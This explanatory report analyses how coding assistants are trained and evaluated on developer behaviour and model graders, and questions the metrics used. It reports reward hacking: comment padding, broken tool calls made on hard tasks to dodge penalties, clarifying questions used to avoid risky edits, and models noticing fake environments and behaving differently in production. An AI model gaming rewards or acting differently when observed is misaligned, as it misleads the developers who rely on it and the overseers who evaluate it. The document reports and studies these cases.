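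Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. Most completions either stayed almost intact or were deleted entirely, and in 36% of cases the developer's own additions made up less than 5% of the final code. Deleting a completion without replacing it gives little more information than rejecting it with Escape, so the advantage of edits applies to only part of the data.

A language model sorted the edits by type. About 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adjusted names or values, and 9% removed the completion. The first category doesn't separate corrections, such as fixing the age check, from new features, though only a correction shows that the original suggestion was wrong.

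Liang and colleagues then fine-tuned six small open models to predict the final version of a piece of code from the completion and the developer's first edit. The predictions became more similar to what developers wrote, mostly in the models with the most room to improve. On one similarity measure, the weakest model's score rose from 0.45 to 0.77 and the strongest model's from 0.80 to 0.81. The gains were smallest for edits that changed what the code did, the most common kind.

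On 15 problems that the researchers wrote themselves, the best fine-tuned model scored 0.53 out of 1 for correct edits, against 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 without fine-tuning. Undoing the developer's change and restoring the original completion accounted for 71% of the large models' errors. The fine-tuned models changed fewer lines unnecessarily (1.5 on average, against 3.5), but they sometimes relied too heavily on the developer's edit and left unfinished code alone. The researchers had no tests for the developers' files, so similarity on those files doesn't show that the predicted code works.

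### Augment's reward from developer behaviour

*Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024) describes Augment's method of the same name. It reports that the company had found human labelling impractical, since a person might need a whole day to understand a million-line project well enough to label one example. Asking developers to choose between two suggestions would interrupt their work. Public code was a poor substitute because it is mostly finished, whereas code in an editor is full of half-written functions and missing imports.

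Augment therefore saved the project's contents and the editor's state at regular intervals, along with every change to the text. From these records, it could reconstruct what the developer could see at any moment and what they did next. It used the records to train a reward model, which predicts how good an output is, and then trained the completion model by reinforcement learning to get higher scores from the reward model.

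Dong doesn't say how a sequence of text changes becomes a score. The reward model could predict whether code survives, how close a suggestion is to what the developer typed, or something else. Dong says only that Augment moved away from ranking several responses, which let it train the reward model on 100 times more data than it had in valid comparison pairs. Dong also reports that Augment's own reinforcement learning algorithm lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, by more than 8% compared with traditional methods. An 8% reduction makes the typical next token about 9% more probable. Dong doesn't say which text Augment measured perplexity on.

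The post's main claim is that accuracy improved on Augment's internal benchmark, but it gives two different sizes for the gain. According to the text, the gain was as large as that from doubling the model's size or using 10 times more fine-tuning data. According to the chart's caption, it was similar to doubling the model or the data. The mismatch remained after the company updated the page in September 2026. Dong reports no acceptance rates or A/B test and does not describe the benchmark, so the size of the improvement is unknown outside the company.

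According to the post, Augment used data from its own development work and from users who had opted in and contributed suitably licensed open-source code. It used no proprietary customer code. This source is narrower than Cursor's and probably less varied, but Augment could collect much more detail from it.

In *Planned March 31 sunset for Next Edit and Completions* (2026), Augment Code announced that it would end both features for all plans except Enterprise. The company said their use had declined as developers moved to agents.

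### How Echo turns editing into training examples

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent applied its method of the same name to CodeBuddy, its coding assistant. (The Dong who led this work is not the author of Augment's post.) More than 10,000 developers at Tencent Cloud used the assistant every day, each sending an average of 273 completion requests, or about 2.7 million a day in total.

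Echo uses the developer's edit as a training target. Its central assumption is that developers are responsible for the result, so the code they leave in place is the correct answer to the original request. In the age check, suppose the developer has typed the first line of the function above an older function for printing tickets. The assistant proposes `return age > 18` and the developer presses Tab, but this time they notice the mistake and change `>` to `>=`.

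At the moment of the request, Echo records the code before the cursor, which ends with the new function's first line, and the code after it, which begins with the ticket printer. These two blocks are the anchors, and the developer's work will go between them.

Echo treats the task as unfinished as long as both anchors remain in the file and the cursor is between them. The task ends when the developer edits a different file, or changes or deletes an anchor. Suppose the developer fixes the age check, writes another function for student discounts, then opens the file that holds the prices. Echo takes everything between the anchors, which is the corrected line and the discount function.

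The method produces the same example whether the developer pressed Tab or ignored the suggestion and typed `return age >= 18` by hand, because the gap contains the same text either way. But the rule for ending a task could end it too early. If the first anchor includes the top of the file, adding an import there would change the anchor, and Echo would take whatever was in the gap at that point, even if the developer hadn't finished.

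**Trimming.** A language model then cuts the text down to the piece the developer needed at the time of the request, here `return age >= 18`. It drops the discount function, which depends on decisions the developer may not have made yet, because training on it would teach the coding assistant to guess. The trimmed text also has to be short enough for a person to check in seconds. Dong and colleagues say the language model changes only the length and layout, not the logic, but they don't report how often that held.

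**Filtering.** Another check, also based on a language model, looks for conflicts between the situation and the recorded text. If the developer seems to be deleting code or moving around the file, the right suggestion is usually nothing, so Echo drops the example if the gap contains code. It also drops the example if the situation seems to call for code but the gap is empty. A further check removes code with invalid syntax or inconsistent variables, along with passwords, malicious patterns and personal information. The corrected age check passes all of these filters.

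Dong and colleagues changed the natural proportions of Echo's training data. With 50,000 examples, the best ratio of "suggest nothing" examples to examples containing code was 1 to 10, or roughly 4,500 empty examples. More than that made the model too reluctant to offer suggestions. Echo's model learns when to suggest nothing by imitating these examples, not from penalties as Cursor's Tab does, so the company has to choose how many to include. Dong and colleagues think the share of empty examples should fall as the dataset grows, because the pattern is easy to learn. They also added medium-length examples and cut back on very short, very long and unusual ones, such as large pasted blocks.

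**Training.** The last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For each example, training lowers

−Σ log P(next token of the target | code before, code after)

which makes the target more probable one token at a time. The starting point was DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, an open model with 6.7 billion weights, after further training on 500 billion tokens of code. The main dataset of 50,000 examples was less than 2% of the number of requests CodeBuddy received in a single day, so Tencent could afford to throw most of its data away.

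If the developer instead misses the mistake, as in the original version of the story, they press Tab and move to another file, leaving `return age > 18` in the gap. The line is valid code and uses its variable consistently, so it passes the filters, and the next round of training treats the model's mistake as the correct answer. The developer's fix the following day adds a single character, which would at best make a very short example, and Echo mostly leaves those out.

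### What the two comparisons show

Dong and colleagues report the acceptance rate and the "generation rate", which is the assistant's share of all the code written in a session.

| | Acceptance rate | Generation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent Cloud developers, at the start | 25.7% | 35.2% |
| Tencent Cloud developers, five months later | 35.7% | 38.3% |
| External users, model trained without Echo | 25.0% | 36.1% |
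| External users, model trained with Echo | 37.6% | 40.6% |

Tencent's figures for its own developers compare results over time, starting with a model fine-tuned on conventional data and continuing through five months of improvements to the Echo pipeline. No group of developers kept the old model throughout, so changes to the editor plugin, the mix of projects or the developers' habits could account for part of the rise.

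The external figures compare two models, which is closer to a proper test. But the paper doesn't report whether Tencent assigned users to the models at random, how many users there were, or whether both models ran at the same time. The gains appeared in every language group it lists, with acceptance in Python rising from 24.8% to 41.8%. An improvement this large and consistent probably isn't all due to chance, though a change in the product could also affect every language at once.

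Tencent also trained models on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples. BLEU scores on Tencent's own benchmark generally rose with more data, with some outliers that the researchers attribute to unstable training. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference, so the higher scores show that the models' output looked more like the reference code, but not that more of it ran correctly.

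### Whether the metrics can be gamed

Dong and colleagues rely on these two rates instead of public benchmarks, which they say encourage models to learn the test. They call their own metrics "un-gamifiable". They write that acceptance shows how often developers include the model's proposals in their final commits. But their definition counts suggestions that the user adopted, and doesn't require the code to still be there at the commit.

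An assistant can raise its acceptance rate without writing better code by hiding weak suggestions or shortening them. Echo could have done either, because its model learns when to suggest nothing and how to write text that a person can check in seconds.

The published numbers suggest that something of the sort happened. For every 10,000 characters of code written in a session, the assistant at Tencent Cloud originally contributed 3,520, with an acceptance rate of 25.7%. If accepted suggestions are about as long as refused ones, it must have offered about 13,700 characters. Five months later it contributed 3,830 at 35.7%, which means it offered about 10,700, or 22% less suggested text for the same amount of code. The same calculation gives a fall of 25% for external users and about a third for those writing C and C++. The paper doesn't report the number of suggestions or their length, though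 the caption of its table for external users defines an average suggestion length that the table doesn't include.

Hiding suggestions tends to lower the generation rate, as de Moor and colleagues found at JetBrains. At Tencent, both the generation rate and the acceptance rate rose. Showing fewer suggestions can't explain that on its own, so Echo's model was probably also better at predicting what developers would accept. The generation rate rose much less, though, by 9% in relative terms against 39% for the acceptance rate.

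A company can also raise the generation rate by proposing longer or more repetitive code that developers accept for convenience. Tencent adjusted the mix of training examples using offline benchmarks and A/B tests of live use. If those tests used the same two rates, the company was tuning the model to improve the numbers it then reported.

Changes to the editor alone can also affect these numbers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes A/B tests in which Microsoft randomly assigned VS Code users to versions of the editor that ran the same model. In one test, the editor waited for the whole response instead of showing the useful part as it arrived. Users saw 6.5% fewer suggestions and accepted 10.2% fewer, so the acceptance rate was about 4% lower in relative terms. In another, the editor stopped bringing back suggestions that the user had already ignored,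 and explicit dismissals fell by 22.4%. If Tencent made a similar change to its plugin during the five months, the effect of that change could not be separated from an improvement in the model.

### When the final code is a compromise

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a developer leaves behind may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick hack, and they expect this problem to matter more as the model improves. In the ticket shop, a developer who wants to test the payment page first might make the age check `return True`, planning to write the real one later. Once they open another file, Echo would treat `return True` as the correct code. It is short, valid and easy to check, so the filters are unlikely to remove it. If developers often do this, the model will learn to suggest placeholders where the code needs a real rule.

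Waiting longer would catch some of these cases. Echo currently tracks edits for minutes to hours, and Dong and colleagues want to extend that to days or weeks. But the longer the wait, the harder it is to tell which suggestion led to which final code, and the studies of code survival found that most later changes were not bug fixes. A target taken a month later might include the new rule for student tickets along with the corrected age.

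They also propose an automated system, not yet built, to judge whether a developer's final code meets a high standard before the model learns from it. This would weaken an advantage of Echo, which currently relies on the developer's judgement instead of a test of correctness, so nobody has to define what correct means for each project. A system that could reliably reject a developer's final code would need that definition, and if it had one, it could grade the model's suggestions directly.

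## GitHub Copilot in 2025 and 2026: retained code and model graders in place of acceptance

Cursor and Tencent both train on what developers do with suggestions, but GitHub's published work moved away from that. In 2022 its researchers picked acceptance rate as the best single measure of Copilot. In 2025 the company reported that it also judges models by how much accepted code users keep, and that it trains its next edit models on scores from another language model. *The road to better completions* (2025) explains that GitHub had optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions.

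### Acceptance rate against characters kept

GitHub doesn't explain what the original optimisation involved. It may have trained models on acceptance, as Cursor does, or only chosen the models and filter settings that raised the acceptance rate. Either could produce the bias GitHub describes.

The new measure, accepted and retained characters (ARC), counts the characters a user accepts and doesn't revert within 30 seconds or 5 minutes. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* defines it as an average per user and caps each user's count at 35,000 characters, presumably so that a few heavy users don't dominate the result.

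The invented numbers below show how the two measures can give conflicting results. Each assistant shows 100 suggestions. The third assistant is the same as the second but adds a 40-character comment to every suggestion.

| | Short suggestions | Longer suggestions | Longer suggestions with a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per suggestion | 20 | 120 | 160 |
| Suggestions accepted | 40 | 25 | 24 |
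| Characters kept per accepted suggestion | 18 | 84 | 124 |
| Acceptance rate | 40% | 25% | 24% |
| Accepted and retained characters | 720 | 2,100 | 2,976 |

The assistant with short suggestions clearly has the highest acceptance rate, but the one with longer suggestions leaves almost three times as much code in the file. Adding comments raises ARC by another 42% because few people bother to delete a harmless comment, even though the comments do no more of the developer's work. ARC therefore has its own bias, towards length.

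GitHub reported that its new completion model had 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate. If the first figure is a total per user and both models showed the same number of suggestions, each accepted suggestion added about 7% more retained characters on average (1.20 ÷ 1.12 ≈ 1.07). But GitHub doesn't give the number of suggestions or users, and the first figure could also mean characters per suggestion.

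### The completion model that wrote too many comments

GitHub first trained the new completion model on code from nearly 10 million repositories. It then used supervised fine-tuning on synthetic examples to teach the model to fill a gap at the cursor, because chat models tended to repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with rewards for three things:

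- Quality: the code compiles and follows the project's style.
- Relevance: the suggestion fits the file and the task.
- Helpfulness: the suggestion saves manual work and uses up-to-date libraries.

None of these three criteria is a user's response. GitHub doesn't say how it calculates the rewards, but a language model probably supplies at least part of them, because GitHub also uses one to score candidate models on the same criteria. If so, a high score from that model would partly show that the training had worked as designed, and GitHub would need other evidence that the suggestions were good. It collects some by running completions inside real projects to see whether they build and pass their tests, and by comparing acceptance and ARC in A/B tests.

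An early version of this training produced completions that were too long and full of comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking. GitHub doesn't say which part of the reward caused it, but comments can't stop code from compiling and can look helpful to a grader. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. The rewards GitHub describes don't depend on users pressing Tab, so leaving users out of the reward doesn't by itself prevent reward hacking.

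### Next edit suggestions

GitHub launched its next edit model in February 2025. GitHub says its first attempt, trained on the company's own pull requests, did worse than a general-purpose model with no special training. It rarely edited unfinished code or the line the developer was typing, and often suggested nothing. A pull request shows the finished change, but not the order in which the developer made the edits or what they tried and abandoned. It also contains almost no examples of moments when the model should suggest nothing. GitHub doesn't explain why a model trained without such examples suggested too little rather than too much, but the model had seen very little half-written code and may not have learned what to do with it.

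GitHub then recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company. Training on a smaller set of carefully chosen edits produced a better model than training on a larger, less selective set. Supervised fine-tuning on these sessions produced GitHub's first model to beat the general-purpose ones.

Supervised fine-tuning shows a model what a good edit looks like but not what makes an edit bad, and it needs a known correct edit for every example. GitHub therefore added reinforcement learning with a model grader, a large reasoning model that scores each suggestion against written criteria. The grader can score a suggestion without a record of what the developer did next, so GitHub could train on far more code. GitHub staff regularly read the model's output and update the criteria. One criterion is whether the change is easy to read in the editor, which affects how quickly a developer can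 judge it.

GitHub published A/B results for three releases, each compared with the model in use at the time. The last column is an estimate based on GitHub's figures.

| Release in 2025 | Shown rate | Acceptance rate | Hide rate | Estimated change in accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

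The estimate multiplies the shown rate by the acceptance rate. For November, this gives 0.755 × 1.265 ≈ 0.955. It assumes that the percentages are relative changes and that users in both groups gave the assistant the same number of opportunities to make suggestions. JetBrains' trigger test suggests that the second assumption is only roughly true.

Only the April release clearly got developers to accept more suggestions. In May and November, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions stayed the same or fell slightly, so the benefit was fewer interruptions. GitHub released the May version in response to complaints that the model suggested too much, and says it added more training examples where the right answer is no edit. Other developers had asked for a model that suggests edits more readily.

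### A grader's verdict as the reward

GitHub and Microsoft have since combined completion, next edits and long-distance edits in one model. The old system called separate models in a fixed order, always starting with completion, and could make up to four requests before anything appeared. If a developer had typed `Fa` where `Fish` made more sense, the completion model could only continue from `Fa`, while the new model can replace `Fa` with `Fish`. The new model outputs a list of small changes, each with a file, a line number, the lines to delete and the lines to add. The editor can show the next change as soon as the developer accepts the one before.

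*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* explains the reward in detail. For each situation in the training data, the model makes eight attempts, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 or 0:

- If the correct response is to suggest nothing, an attempt that suggests nothing gets 1 and any edit gets 0.
- If the correct response is an edit and the model suggests nothing, a model grader decides whether staying silent was reasonable.
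- If both contain an edit, a model grader scores the attempt from 0 to 1, and the reward is 1 if the score is at least 0.8. The grader sees the known correct edit as an example of a good answer, but the attempt doesn't have to match it.
- Fixed rules can set the reward to 0, for instance if the edit stops code from compiling or repeats lines that are already there.

The update to the weights depends on how each attempt compares with the others. Suppose six of the eight attempts pass and the baseline is the average reward of all eight, 0.75. A passing attempt then counts as +0.25 and a failing one as −0.75. If all eight pass or all eight fail, there is no difference to learn from, so the teams leave out situations that are too easy or too hard for the current model. Cursor can't compare attempts this way because it gets one response to one suggestion.

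In the age check, `return age > 18` compiles, so it would pass the rules. The grader might detect the mistake if the surrounding code shows that the shop sells to 18-year-olds. But if the developer in the recording had typed `>`, and the mistake got through the data filter, the grader would receive the faulty line as its example of a good answer.

Users' responses still affect the reward indirectly. The teams compared the grader's verdicts on recorded suggestions with what users had done, and had a coding agent rewrite the grader's instructions to reduce the disagreements. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer, where "wrongly" means in disagreement with the recorded outcome. If a hurried developer had accepted `>` and the grader failed it, that would count as the grader's mistake, so the grader may have been right in some of the 8.4%.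 The teams acknowledge that these signals are noisy. Users' responses still have a much weaker effect than in Cursor's training, because one keypress can only contribute to a change in the written instructions.

The main grader also missed some kinds of fault. For example, when a developer was adding a password field after the email field throughout a form, the model sometimes wrote the right line in the wrong place, and the grader often didn't catch it. The teams added a separate grader for this fault, which could set the reward to 0 on its own. They didn't add the check to the main grader's instructions because it already had 14 criteria, and they suspected that more would make it worse at checking the others.

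The teams also tried giving extra reward to responses with several changes, because the editor can then show follow-up edits without another request. Models trained with this bonus made slightly more changes (a median of 1.41 per response, against 1.33), but the grader rated fewer of their suggestions acceptable (30.7% against 34.4%). Some had learned to add trivial comments to earn the bonus, much as the completion model had. The teams make no statistical claims, because they compared only nine models of each kind and the models differed in other ways. But they removed the bonus and now leave such trade-offs to the grader, since they think fixed rules are easier to exploit.

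### What changed for users

The teams built the model in two phases. Phase 1 combined the two kinds of next edit suggestion and kept the separate completion model. Phase 2 added completion, so one model handled all three tasks. The control group used the original three models in Phase 1 and the Phase 1 system in Phase 2. In the table, an asterisk marks changes that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

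| Change per user | Phase 1 | Phase 2, new model only | Phase 2, new model and editor changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | +2.3%* | +7.7% | +4.8%* |
| Suggestions accepted | −2.6%* | +2.9%* | +4.4%* |
| Suggestions dismissed | +16.0%* | +12.2% | −10.1% |
| Characters kept after 30 seconds | +2.9%* | −13.3% | −3.3%* |
| Characters kept after 5 minutes | +1.3%* | −11.6% | −2.4%* |
| Time to display a suggestion | −6.8% | −10.8% | −11.0% |

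In Phase 1, the clear gains were in speed and cost. The model also wrote 59% less text per response than the old next edit model, mainly because it no longer copied out unchanged lines. The teams wanted to keep quality the same and found no significant loss, but the 95% confidence interval for dismissals ran from a 3% fall to a 35% rise, so a substantial increase was quite possible.

The middle column shows why GitHub wanted a measure other than acceptance. With the new model alone, users accepted about as many suggestions as before but kept 12–13% fewer characters, a loss that counting acceptances alone would not have revealed.

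The teams had seen a worse loss when they first removed the completion model without retraining, and suspected that some suggestions were too short. Developers might accept the start of a change, then rewrite or delete it because the rest was missing. The teams had a language model rewrite 908 short completions into complete ones, gave these extra weight in training, and added a grader that fails incomplete suggestions. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters, but several later candidates still had significant losses in characters kept.

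The last column describes the system that users received. Its 10% fall in dismissals has a p-value of 0.045, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 4.5% of the time if the two systems were the same. But the teams reported 12 measures for each experiment, so some are likely to look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment for this, divides the 5% threshold by the number of measures, which lowers it to about 0.4%. The gains in speed meet that threshold, but the fall in dismissals doesn't. The teams also used the same experiments to choose the final model and to report its results, which tends to exaggerate the effects.

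Most of the drop in dismissals probably came from an editor change that stopped ignored suggestions from coming back. With the model unchanged, it cut dismissals by 22.4% and had no significant effect on acceptances or characters kept. This test and the last column of the table used the same group of users with the final system, so the two results can be combined. Without the editor change, dismissals would have been about 16% higher than under the old system (0.899 ÷ 0.776 ≈ 1.16), although both figures are uncertain. If GitHub had trained directly on dismissals before fixing the editor, it would have penalised the model for dismissals the editor caused.

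### Why better test scores didn't predict what users kept

A/B testing every candidate would be slow, so the teams first scored models on recorded situations and coding problems. They later compared those scores with the A/B results of 20 candidates, separately for each phase. They used rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the candidates in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

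One benchmark removes a piece of working code, has the model fill it in, and runs tests on the result. When the missing piece spanned several lines, scores correlated only weakly with characters kept after 5 minutes (0.22 in Phase 1 and 0.36 in Phase 2). Another benchmark replays recorded situations and has a model grader accept or reject each suggestion. Users tended to dismiss fewer suggestions from candidates with a higher ratio of grader acceptances to rejections (correlations of −0.71 and −0.45), but they didn't reliably keep more of those candidates' code. Each phase had at most ten experiments, and none of the displayed correlations was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

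So there isn't good evidence that any of these benchmarks predicts users' behaviour. The test scores still matter, because the studies of merged code found that correctness and retention are different.

### A grader or the Tab key

The unified model has a published measure of whether its code works, which Cursor hasn't provided for Tab. Before reinforcement learning, the Phase 1 model passed the tests on 53.9% of the problems with several missing lines. This rose to 75.9% after two rounds and to 82.3% in Phase 2. The reward didn't involve running these tests, so the model didn't just get better at scoring well with its grader. However, the teams used the benchmark to choose between versions, which may have raised the scores a little.

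A grader also lets a company find faults before users encounter them, and correct them one at a time. But the grader also makes mistakes, and people have to find those. The unified model needed 173 reinforcement learning runs in Phase 1 and 35 in Phase 2. In one early round, two candidates had high grader scores and clean A/B results, but the teams' own engineers found that they made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put lines in the wrong place.

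The grader also has no information about what a particular developer wants at a particular moment, and users' responses are most informative about this. A refusal, for example, is often better evidence about timing than about code. GitHub said in 2025 that it was exploring a model that suggests more or less often depending on what each developer accepts, dismisses or ignores. The 2026 paper lists a similar plan, with settings for how often the model makes suggestions and how large they are. GitHub could then use the responses to adjust when the model makes a suggestion without treating every Tab press as proof that the code is right.

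Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model. GitHub's November 2025 release and Cursor's Tab had similar published results, each raising the acceptance rate by more than a quarter while showing over a fifth fewer suggestions. The products and starting models were different, so these results don't show which method is better. They do show that a company can raise acceptance that much without using it as the reward.

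### Whose accepted code GitHub may train on

GitHub started its next edit model with volunteers inside the company, but the training programme it announced in 2026 covers individual users unless they opt out. Business, student and teacher accounts are exempt, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement don't have to opt out again.

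GitHub lists accepted and modified code among the data it may use, along with interactions with inline suggestions, which would presumably include dismissals. Under its less specific terms of service, effective from 27 April, users license their "Inputs" and "Outputs" for training. An Output is anything an AI feature generates, whether or not the user accepts it. An Input is any content or context the feature receives, including code in the user's workspace.

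If a Pro user accepts `return age > 18` and later changes it to `return age >= 18`, the faulty line is an Output, and the corrected line becomes an Input when Copilot next reads that part of the file. This applies in private repositories too. GitHub says it doesn't train on private code that is only stored on its servers, but it may train on whatever Copilot processes while the user works. It may also share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. Opting out stops only future collection and use.

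These documents don't specify whether GitHub will use an accepted suggestion to evaluate a model, as an example for the model to imitate, or as a reward. In the 2026 paper, the teams used acceptances and dismissals to evaluate the model and adjust the grader, but the terms are broad enough to also allow training directly on acceptance.

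## Cursor Composer: reinforcement learning from how users respond to an agent

Unlike GitHub, which put a grader between its users' keypresses and the reward, Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, directly on how users respond. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described extending the live training behind Tab to Composer, so that users' responses to one version of the agent help train the next. They call this real-time RL. Their company blog post also explains two ways in which the training went wrong.

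### One reward for many steps

Tab makes one suggestion, and the user responds within seconds. Composer answers a request with a series of tool calls, which are instructions to the editor to read a file, search the project, run a command or change some code. Suppose the owner of the ticket shop asks for an age limit. Composer might take 40 steps to read six files, edit three, write a test and run it. One of those steps writes `return age > 18`. An hour later the owner writes back that 18-year-olds can't buy tickets. A reward of −1 for that reply applies to the whole response, so it makes the 39 harmless steps less probable along with the faulty one.

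Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that it gets harder as the agent's work gets longer. Training can still succeed, because harmless steps also occur in responses that users liked and the errors average out, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose that reading the shop's rules before editing raises the share of satisfied users from 70% to 75%. If a satisfied user gives a reward of +1 and a dissatisfied user gives −1, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50. It would take roughly 600 responses with that step and 600 without it to distinguish a difference that small from chance.

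Simulated training can compare many attempts at the same task, as GitHub's does. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that runs the model for Cursor during training, mentions 16 or 128 attempts. A live user responds to only one attempt, so it is hard to tell whether a bad result came from a poor attempt or a hard request.

### Why Cursor trains on live users anyway

Jackson and colleagues' main reason for training on real users' responses is that a person is harder to simulate than a computer. Cursor can copy a project and its tools into a sandbox and get something close to a real user's machine. Simulating the user would require knowing what they meant by a vague request and when they would lose patience. A language model could simulate the user, but its mistakes about people would become part of the training.

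Even the copy of the computer has to match the real one closely. Cassano says the model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment, and it then tries tricks to raise its reward there and behaves differently in production.

But live training, which Dzhulgakov describes as the cherry on top, can't replace simulation. People stop using a bad agent and then provide no feedback, so Cursor has to train Composer to a good standard first. Cassano also calls the live method inefficient, because each update has to be very large and expensive chips sit idle while the data comes in. Failed live experiments also waste customers' time, whereas failed simulations only waste some of the company's computing time.

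### The five-hour cycle

Each round of live training has five stages:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version of Composer.
2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program calculates a change to all the weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its evaluations to check for serious regressions. These include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' sessions.
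5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model.

A round takes about five hours, so the rewards nearly always come from the version being trained, as the policy gradient requires. Most feedback arrives within an hour, soon enough to be used in the same round. If a shop owner finds the faulty age check the next day, the model is already four or five versions ahead, and the feedback comes too late.

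Jackson and colleagues say only that part of the reward comes from the agent's edits. On the podcast, Cassano declined to describe it, though he said Cursor looks for signals that the user was "happy or sad" with a response. The closest thing to a description is in *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz's post about the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. In A/B tests of that software, Cursor tracks a "Keep Rate", the fraction of the agent's changes still in the codebase after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's next message and judge whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a strong sign of success, and pasting in a stack trace (the list of function calls that a program prints when it crashes) counts as a sign of failure.

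Heule and Katz present these measures as ways to compare versions, not as rewards. But the measures match the two that Jackson and colleagues report, and Cursor was already measuring code retention and dissatisfied requests in November 2025, when it credited a better search tool with improving both. The rewards are probably similar to these measures.

### Gains of two or three percent

Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 with users on the Auto setting. Agent edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%.

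These are small changes. If the figure is a relative change and 10% of responses drew a dissatisfied reply before, the new rate would be about 9.7%, or one fewer complaint in every 320 responses. Cursor would need around 70,000 independent responses in each group for that difference to be statistically significant. It probably had far more, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or confidence interval.

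Jackson and colleagues also don't report how long an edit had to last to count as persisting, how many rounds of training separated the two versions, whether the percentages are relative changes, or whether the agent's code worked more often. Latency also fell, so people may complain less simply because they wait less, and they don't say whether the reward included speed.

### Broken tool calls

Composer sometimes makes a tool call that can't run, for instance by leaving out a required file name. Cursor originally discarded examples with an invalid call, so these responses could never earn a negative reward, and Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

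An example with invented numbers shows how that increases the model's reward. Out of 100 requests, 80 are easy and 20 are hard. Users end up satisfied with 90% of the easy requests and 20% of the hard ones. The model gets a reward of +1 for each satisfied user and −1 for each dissatisfied one. Suppose a broken call ends the response and leaves the user with nothing.

| | Satisfied users | Average reward if Cursor discards broken calls | Average reward if a broken call counts as −1 |
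|---|---|---|---|
| Composer attempts every request | 76 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Composer breaks a call on the hard ones | 72 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Under the old rule, the average covers only the 80 easy requests, so it rises from 0.52 to 0.80 while four more users are left unhappy. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. The 20 failures then count toward the average, and attempting the hard requests becomes the better policy because a 20% chance of success is better than certain failure.

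Broken calls could become more common without being rewarded. Real attempts at hard requests received an average reward of −0.6, so each update made them less likely. Broken calls were left out of the updates, so they gained the probability that real attempts lost. In a toy model with a step size of 1, where 2% of responses to hard requests initially contain a broken call, the share takes about 22 updates to reach 4% and only about 23 more to reach 50%. An engineer monitoring the rate of broken calls would have seen little change at first, then a rapid rise.

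Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the new penalty applies only to the broken tool call or to the whole response. If it applies to the whole response, one broken call among 200 could penalize work the user was happy with.

### Questions instead of edits

In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward.

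Cursor wants this up to a point. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns +1, one that the user undoes earns −1, and a question earns 0. If a request is so vague that the user would keep only 40% of the possible edits, editing earns −0.2 on average, so asking is better for the user and earns a higher reward. On a clear request, where users keep 90% of edits, editing earns 0.8 on average, and the model should make the edit without asking.

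With that reward, Composer would ask questions only when requests were vague. But Jackson and colleagues write that a quirk of the real reward meant the incentive never reversed, so the share of responses containing edits would have kept falling steeply if nobody had stepped in. They don't explain the quirk, but scoring each edit against the average of all recent edits would have this effect. The table applies that rule to five equally common kinds of request. Each figure is the chance that the user keeps the edit minus the average chance for the edits Composer still makes.

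| Chance the user keeps the edit | Reward at first (average 75%) | After Composer stops editing the bottom two (average 85%) | After it stops editing the third (average 90%) | Reward against a fixed bar of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| 85% | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.05 | +0.35 |
| 75% | 0.00 | −0.10 | Asks | +0.25 |
| 65% | −0.10 | Asks | Asks | +0.15 |
| 55% | −0.20 | Asks | Asks | +0.05 |

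Each time Composer stops making its worst edits, the average rises and the next-worst edits fall below it. Composer goes from editing on every request to 60% of them, then 40%, then 20%, even though users would have kept most of the edits in every row. A fixed bar prevents this decline because all five kinds of edit then score above the 0 for a question. An edit on a vague request, with a 30% chance of being kept, still earns −0.20, so the model asks a question instead. Cursor could also subtract a small amount for each question, say 0.1, and the model would then ask only when the chance was below 40%. In practice, Cursor modified the reward function until the behaviour stabilised, but gave no further details.

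This also affects how to read the A/B test, because edit persistence is a share of the edits Composer makes. Asking instead of editing raises it, much as hiding suggestions raises an acceptance rate. In the example, if Composer asked a question on 8 of every 100 requests, all from the bottom row, average persistence would rise from 75% to about 76.7% with no improvement in any edit. That relative gain of 2.3% is about the size of the one Cursor reported. Jackson and colleagues tracked the editing rate over time, so they may well have ruled this out, but they don't give the rate for the two groups in the test.

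### Which kinds of cheating live users expose

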